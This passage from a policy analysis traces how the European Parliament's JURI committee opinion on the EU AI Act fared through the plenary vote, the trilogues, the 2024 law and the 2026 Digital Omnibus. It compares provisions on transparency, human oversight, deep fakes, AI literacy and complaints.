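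MedTech Europe (2022), the trade association for the medical technology industry, welcomed the opinion two weeks after the vote. It particularly liked that the opinion made human oversight depend on context. It argued that medical AI usually advises a doctor who has the final say, and that human intervention can sometimes make the system work less well and harm the patient. It also supported AI literacy and a stronger Board, provided the Board had enough money and expert staff. It still complained that the bill overlapped with EU law on medical devices. JURI had dealt with this only in part, by letting companies fold some risk management into existing procedures and by removing duplicate incident reports.

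For a bank or an employer using a high-risk system, however, JURI's version was probably more demanding than the Commission's. Organisations that used such systems would have had to assess the risks of their own use, keep logs for at least six months where feasible, and report serious incidents to the supervisory authority as well as to the provider. They would also have been responsible for any use that departed from the instructions. The opinion mainly eased the rules for researchers, open source developers and firms with harmless business products.

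The rights also depended on the technical duties. A bank can only give a customer an explanation that the system's design allows, so every qualification in Article 13 limited what the customer could get under Article 69c. Still, JURI's text was a clear improvement for individuals on this point, because the Commission's proposal gave the customer neither a right to an explanation nor a way to complain under the Act.

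No published response to the opinion from a civil society organisation has been found. Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2021/0106(COD)* is the best evidence of what critics wanted. It lists 134 amendments by Maurel, The Left's shadow rapporteur in JURI. He wanted to ban AI credit scoring and AI systems that monitor workers' performance and behaviour. He also wanted an outside body to assess every high-risk system, whereas the Commission's proposal let most providers assess their own. JURI adopted none of these demands, although its recital on the digital divide closely follows one of his amendments. Ernst's reasons for voting against the opinion are unclear, but her group had asked for much stricter limits than the committee supported.

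## What became of the opinion in the plenary vote, the trilogues and the law

IMCO and LIBE copied JURI's amendments to the four articles under its exclusive competence into the Parliament's position almost word for word. Negotiations with the Council then removed most of what was distinctive in them. JURI's proposals on AI literacy, explanations and representative actions reached the law, the first two in weaker form, but it is hard to show that the final provisions came from JURI.

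### From the committee vote to the law

IMCO and LIBE were already debating some 3,000 amendments of their own on 30 June 2022, more than two months before JURI voted on its opinion, Agence Europe reported. They adopted their joint report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The published report includes the other committees' opinions as annexes, which is partly why it runs to 665 pages (European Parliament, 2023).

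On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament figures). Trilogue meetings followed in June, July, September and October. The final round lasted more than 37 hours and produced a deal on 8 December, according to Agence Europe. IMCO and LIBE approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament figures). The law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

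The European Parliament's October 2023 overview of the bill lists Axel Voss, JURI's rapporteur, as rapporteur for an associated committee, a role that gave him no automatic place in the trilogues. But he was also the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, one of the lead committees, and the Parliament's rules put the lead committees' shadow rapporteurs on the negotiating team. He therefore had a claim to a seat through LIBE, where his job was to represent his political group. There is no known public account of what he argued in the trilogues or whether he defended JURI's text there.

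### JURI's own articles

The rules obliged IMCO and LIBE to accept JURI's amendments to Articles 13, 14, 52 and 69 without a vote, and they did. One sign of this is that Articles 13 and 52 of the June 2023 text on EUR-Lex still referred to "users", as JURI's opinion had, although the lead committees had changed the term to "deployers" in the definitions.

The table compares the main changes. Numbers in brackets are those of the final law where they differ.

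| Provision | JURI, September 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1), transparency | Providers and users can reasonably understand how the system functions | Same | Deployers can interpret the output, as the Commission proposed |
| Article 13(3), instructions | Cover how far the system can explain its decisions, and how to read its logs | Same | Both kept, where applicable or relevant |
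| Article 14(4)(a), understanding | Overseers "sufficiently understand" the system | Same | Overseers "properly understand" it |
| Article 14(4)(e), stopping | System halts in a safe state, with exceptions | Same | System halts in a safe state, with no exceptions |
| Article 14(5), biometric identification | The two people who check a match need competence, training and authority | Same | Same, with a possible exemption from the double check for police, border and asylum authorities |
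| Article 52(1) [50(1)], chatbots | People also learn, where relevant, who is responsible and how to object | Same | People learn only that they are dealing with AI |
| Article 52(2) [50(3)], emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | People must consent | Same | People must be informed |
| Article 52(3) [50(4)], deep fakes | Covers text, but only depictions of people | Same | Covers objects, places and events again, with a separate rule for text |
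| Article 69 [95], codes of conduct | List of topics, plus a person in charge of monitoring | Nearly the same | Shorter list, no monitor |

JURI's exclusive competence therefore worked as the rules provided, but its effect ended once Parliament had adopted its position. It bound the lead committees but not the Council.

The biggest loss for individuals was in Article 13. JURI had wanted providers to use all available technical means to make a system's output interpretable. The law requires only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", the Commission's 2021 wording. Where applicable, providers must still describe a system's capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output.

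JURI's proposals fared better in Article 14, on human oversight. The negotiators kept its requirement that a system stop in a safe state, but dropped the exception for interventions that would harm performance. They also dropped the Commission's demand that overseers "fully understand" the system. The law ties oversight measures to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of its use, which is close to what JURI had proposed.

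Parliament entered the negotiations with two definitions of deep fakes. JURI's, in Article 52, included text and applied only if the depicted person had not consented. The lead committees' new definition, in Article 3, covered audio, images and video and did not mention consent. The law went back to a wider definition, so a fabricated video of an explosion with nobody in it needs a label. AI-generated text needs one only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

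The final law kept JURI's lighter rule for satire, films and similar works almost unchanged. Creators only have to disclose that a work contains AI-generated or manipulated content, in a way that does not spoil the work's display or enjoyment.

### Provisions outside JURI's articles

IMCO and LIBE were free to reject everything else in the opinion. They took up much of it, usually with changes.

| Provision | JURI, September 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Law, 2024 |
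|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Article 4a: operators "shall respect" six principles | Article 4a: operators make their best efforts | No article; recital 27 and a reference in Article 95 |
| AI literacy | Article 4b: duties for companies, the EU and member states | Article 4b: much the same | Article 4: duty for companies, "to their best extent" |
| Complaints | Article 69a: decision within six months | Article 68a: right to complain | Article 85: right to complain, no deadline for a decision |
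| Court action against the authority | Article 69b | Article 68b | None |
| Explanation of decisions | Article 69c: any AI system, given automatically | Article 68c: high-risk systems, on request | Article 86: most listed high-risk uses, on request |
| Representative actions | Article 69d | Article 68d | Article 110 |
| European oversight | Articles 56 to 59a: independent Board with binding powers | Article 56: independent AI Office | Articles 64 to 66: AI Office inside the Commission, advisory Board |
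| Serious incidents | Article 62: 72 hours | Article 62: 72 hours | Article 73: usually 15 days |
| Research before release | Article 2(3a): exempt | Article 2(5d): exempt, except real-world testing | Article 2(8): same exception |
| Open source | Article 2(4a): exempt until in service or paid for | Article 2(5e): components exempt, with exceptions | Article 2(12): systems exempt, with exceptions |
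| Business-to-business systems | Article 2(3b): exempt from high-risk rules if harmless | None | None |

The lead committees weakened the general principles, and the negotiators then weakened them further. According to the European Parliament's summary, operators only had to "make every effort" to follow them. The law mentions the underlying ethical guidelines in a recital and as a possible subject for voluntary codes. These changes removed little of practical value, since JURI's version had already left the principles voluntary for all but high-risk systems.

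AI literacy was the opinion's clearest success. Article 4 of the law, worded much like JURI's Article 4b, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems within the law's scope, not only high-risk ones.

A customer who is refused a loan because of an AI credit score has weaker rights under the Act than JURI wanted. Under Article 86, the customer can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. JURI would have required the bank to send the explanation with the refusal and include the input data. The customer can also complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision and gives the customer no specific right to sue if the authority does nothing.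 Consumer organisations can bring representative actions, the only remedy JURI proposed that was kept in full.

The law also left out the powerful independent Board that JURI had proposed. Parliament had given most of that Board's intended role to an independent AI Office based in Brussels, but the law made the AI Office part of the Commission. The Board consists of representatives of the member states, one of whom chairs it, and it mainly advises and coordinates. JURI had wanted a member-state representative to co-chair the Board with the Commission, so the governments gained more control over the chair than JURI had proposed, and they did not have to accept binding decisions by the Board.

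The negotiators restored the Commission's general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but set shorter limits of ten days for deaths and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. JURI had proposed 72 hours for all serious incidents.

JURI had made payment the main test for the open-source exemption. Under the law, an open-source system loses the exemption if it is high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50, whether or not anyone pays for it. This is probably a better test, since a free hiring system can discriminate as easily as a paid one. The business-to-business exemption was already missing from the scope article that the Parliament adopted in June 2023.

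### How much came from JURI

Matching wording is good evidence of JURI's influence only for the four articles on which it had exclusive competence, because the rules explain how its text on those articles got into the Parliament's position. On other articles, several people were proposing similar things at the same time.

The research exemption is the strongest evidence of JURI's influence outside those articles. Its first sentence in the June 2023 text is nearly identical to JURI's. JURI's opinion empowered the Commission "to adopt delegated acts" to specify the exemption. In the third sentence of the Parliament's version, the Commission is "empowered to may adopt" them, apparently because someone inserted new words without deleting all the old ones. A recital on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into giving consent, also matches JURI's word for word.

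Even so, the sentences could have come from Voss's own amendments rather than JURI's opinion. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel Voss related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments by Voss, including some that he tabled in IMCO and LIBE on 13 June 2022, almost three months before JURI adopted its opinion. If he tabled the same wording there and in JURI, IMCO and LIBE could have taken it directly from him as one of their own negotiators. Voss would still be a source, but this would be little evidence of JURI's influence as a committee.

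The dates also make other sources possible. The draft report by the lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, is dated 20 April (European Parliament, 2022). The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) is dated 14 June. Both came after Voss's first draft of 2 March but before JURI's vote.

The rights to complain and to an explanation are Articles 69a to 69c in the European Parliament's text of JURI's opinion, but cross-references inside the opinion point to Articles 68a, 68b and 68c, the numbers that Parliament used in June 2023. JURI may have moved the articles late in its own drafting, or it may have taken them from a text that already used the other numbers. The mismatch makes it less certain that JURI was the original source.

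The Socialists and Democrats had supplied much of JURI's recital on AI literacy. Benifei belonged to the same group, so the idea could have reached the lead committees without JURI. The proposal for a stronger Board also had wider support. Before the committee vote, Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* named Voss as one of several MEPs who advocated it.

A provision's presence in the law is also weak evidence of JURI's influence if the Council wanted something similar. The Council's position of December 2022 contains an Article 23a on companies that become providers, with the same number and title as JURI's. Governments had been circulating drafts since late 2021, so JURI may have borrowed from them. The Council also proposed its own rules on complaints, according to the European Parliament's overview.

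The European Parliament (2024) cited JURI's opinion in its March 2024 resolution, in a list with those of four other committees. Such citations are standard practice, so this one does not show whether the opinion influenced the law.

JURI probably influenced the Parliament's negotiating position more than most other committees that gave opinions, but its distinctive effect on the final law was modest. This effect is clearest in details of Articles 13, 14 and 50, such as the safe stop and the rule for satire.

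### The Digital Omnibus and JURI's second opinion

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus on AI, to replace the AI literacy duty, under which companies had to ensure that their staff understood the systems they used. The Commission and the member states would instead "encourage" companies to do so. The Commission argued that a single rule did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

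JURI only half-heartedly defended one of the few ideas from its 2022 opinion that had become law. Its opinion of 24 February 2026, annexed to the committee report that the European Parliament (2026) published in March, added to a recital that the change should not completely eliminate companies' obligation. But a recital cannot impose an obligation that the article lacks, and in the article itself JURI only replaced "encourage" with "support", leaving the duty with the Commission and the member states.

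IMCO and LIBE went further with a recital under which providers and deployers would themselves have to "support AI literacy of their staff", a weaker duty than the one in the 2024 law. The two committees adopted their report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

Their text also set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which include Articles 13 and 14. The rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The 2024 law had set August 2026 and August 2027. The text was the Parliament's position before the final negotiations with the Council, so the omnibus that the two institutions adopted later in 2026 may differ from it.

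The rest of JURI's opinion mixed stricter rules with new exemptions, much as in 2022. JURI wanted to:

- ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material;
- keep the public registration of systems whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk category;
- clarify that AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, count as AI systems;
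- exempt systems used only inside a group of companies, with no effect on end users or other people;
- give the smallest companies another 24 months to comply with the high-risk rules.

The exemption for company groups resembles the lost business-to-business exemption. It is stricter about who may use the system but has a wider effect, since it would exempt such systems from everything in the Act except the bans. JURI also changed its approach to companies that adapt other firms' AI. In 2022 it would have treated as a provider any company that adapted a general purpose system to a specific use. In 2026 it wanted to exempt firms that fine-tune systems for clients with the clients' own data, unless they substantially modified a system or changed its purpose.

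One new recital in the opinion stated that the omnibus would not alter the Act's scope, classification of systems or timelines, but other amendments altered all three. This inconsistency may have come from combining proposals from several political groups. The committee adopted the opinion by 18 votes to 6. All the votes against came from the conservative ECR group and the far-right Patriots for Europe.

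IMCO and LIBE also backed a ban on "nudification" systems and kept the registration duty. JURI no longer had exclusive competence over anything, so the overlap again does not show who persuaded whom.

### Vázquez Lázara's votes and statements

Vázquez Lázara was a shadow rapporteur on the 2026 opinion, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, was the rapporteur. The European Parliament's page on Vázquez Lázara lists the opinion among his activities, with his role and Lagodinsky's name. Vázquez Lázara and Voss both voted for the opinion. Vázquez Lázara had a formal part in negotiating this text, which he is not known to have had in 2022, but there is no evidence of which amendments he sought.

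Vázquez Lázara's votes on the Act itself, in the plenary sessions of June 2023 and March 2024, are unconfirmed. The published totals do not identify individual members.

Vázquez Lázara's best-documented public remarks on the Act come from a forum on legal guarantees that he hosted at the Parliament in Brussels, days before the final plenary vote. The Diplomat in Spain reported them in *European Parliament hosts forum on legal safeguards for Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), an article credited to Aquí Europa, one of the event's organisers. He called the EU's framework pioneering and said that legislators would have to update it periodically, but that a solid starting point was crucial. He described the agreement among the political groups as a success and warned that Europe had to act urgently to avoid falling behind in innovation and competitiveness.

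These are general statements of support that many MEPs could have made. The account does not record him mentioning JURI's opinion, the loss of its transparency rules or any particular article. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, who chaired LIBE, was more specific at the same event, describing his committee's work to protect fundamental rights and its support for a ban on mass biometric recognition. Other speakers raised liability for harm caused by AI, which was within JURI's remit, but the account records no comment on it from Vázquez Lázara.
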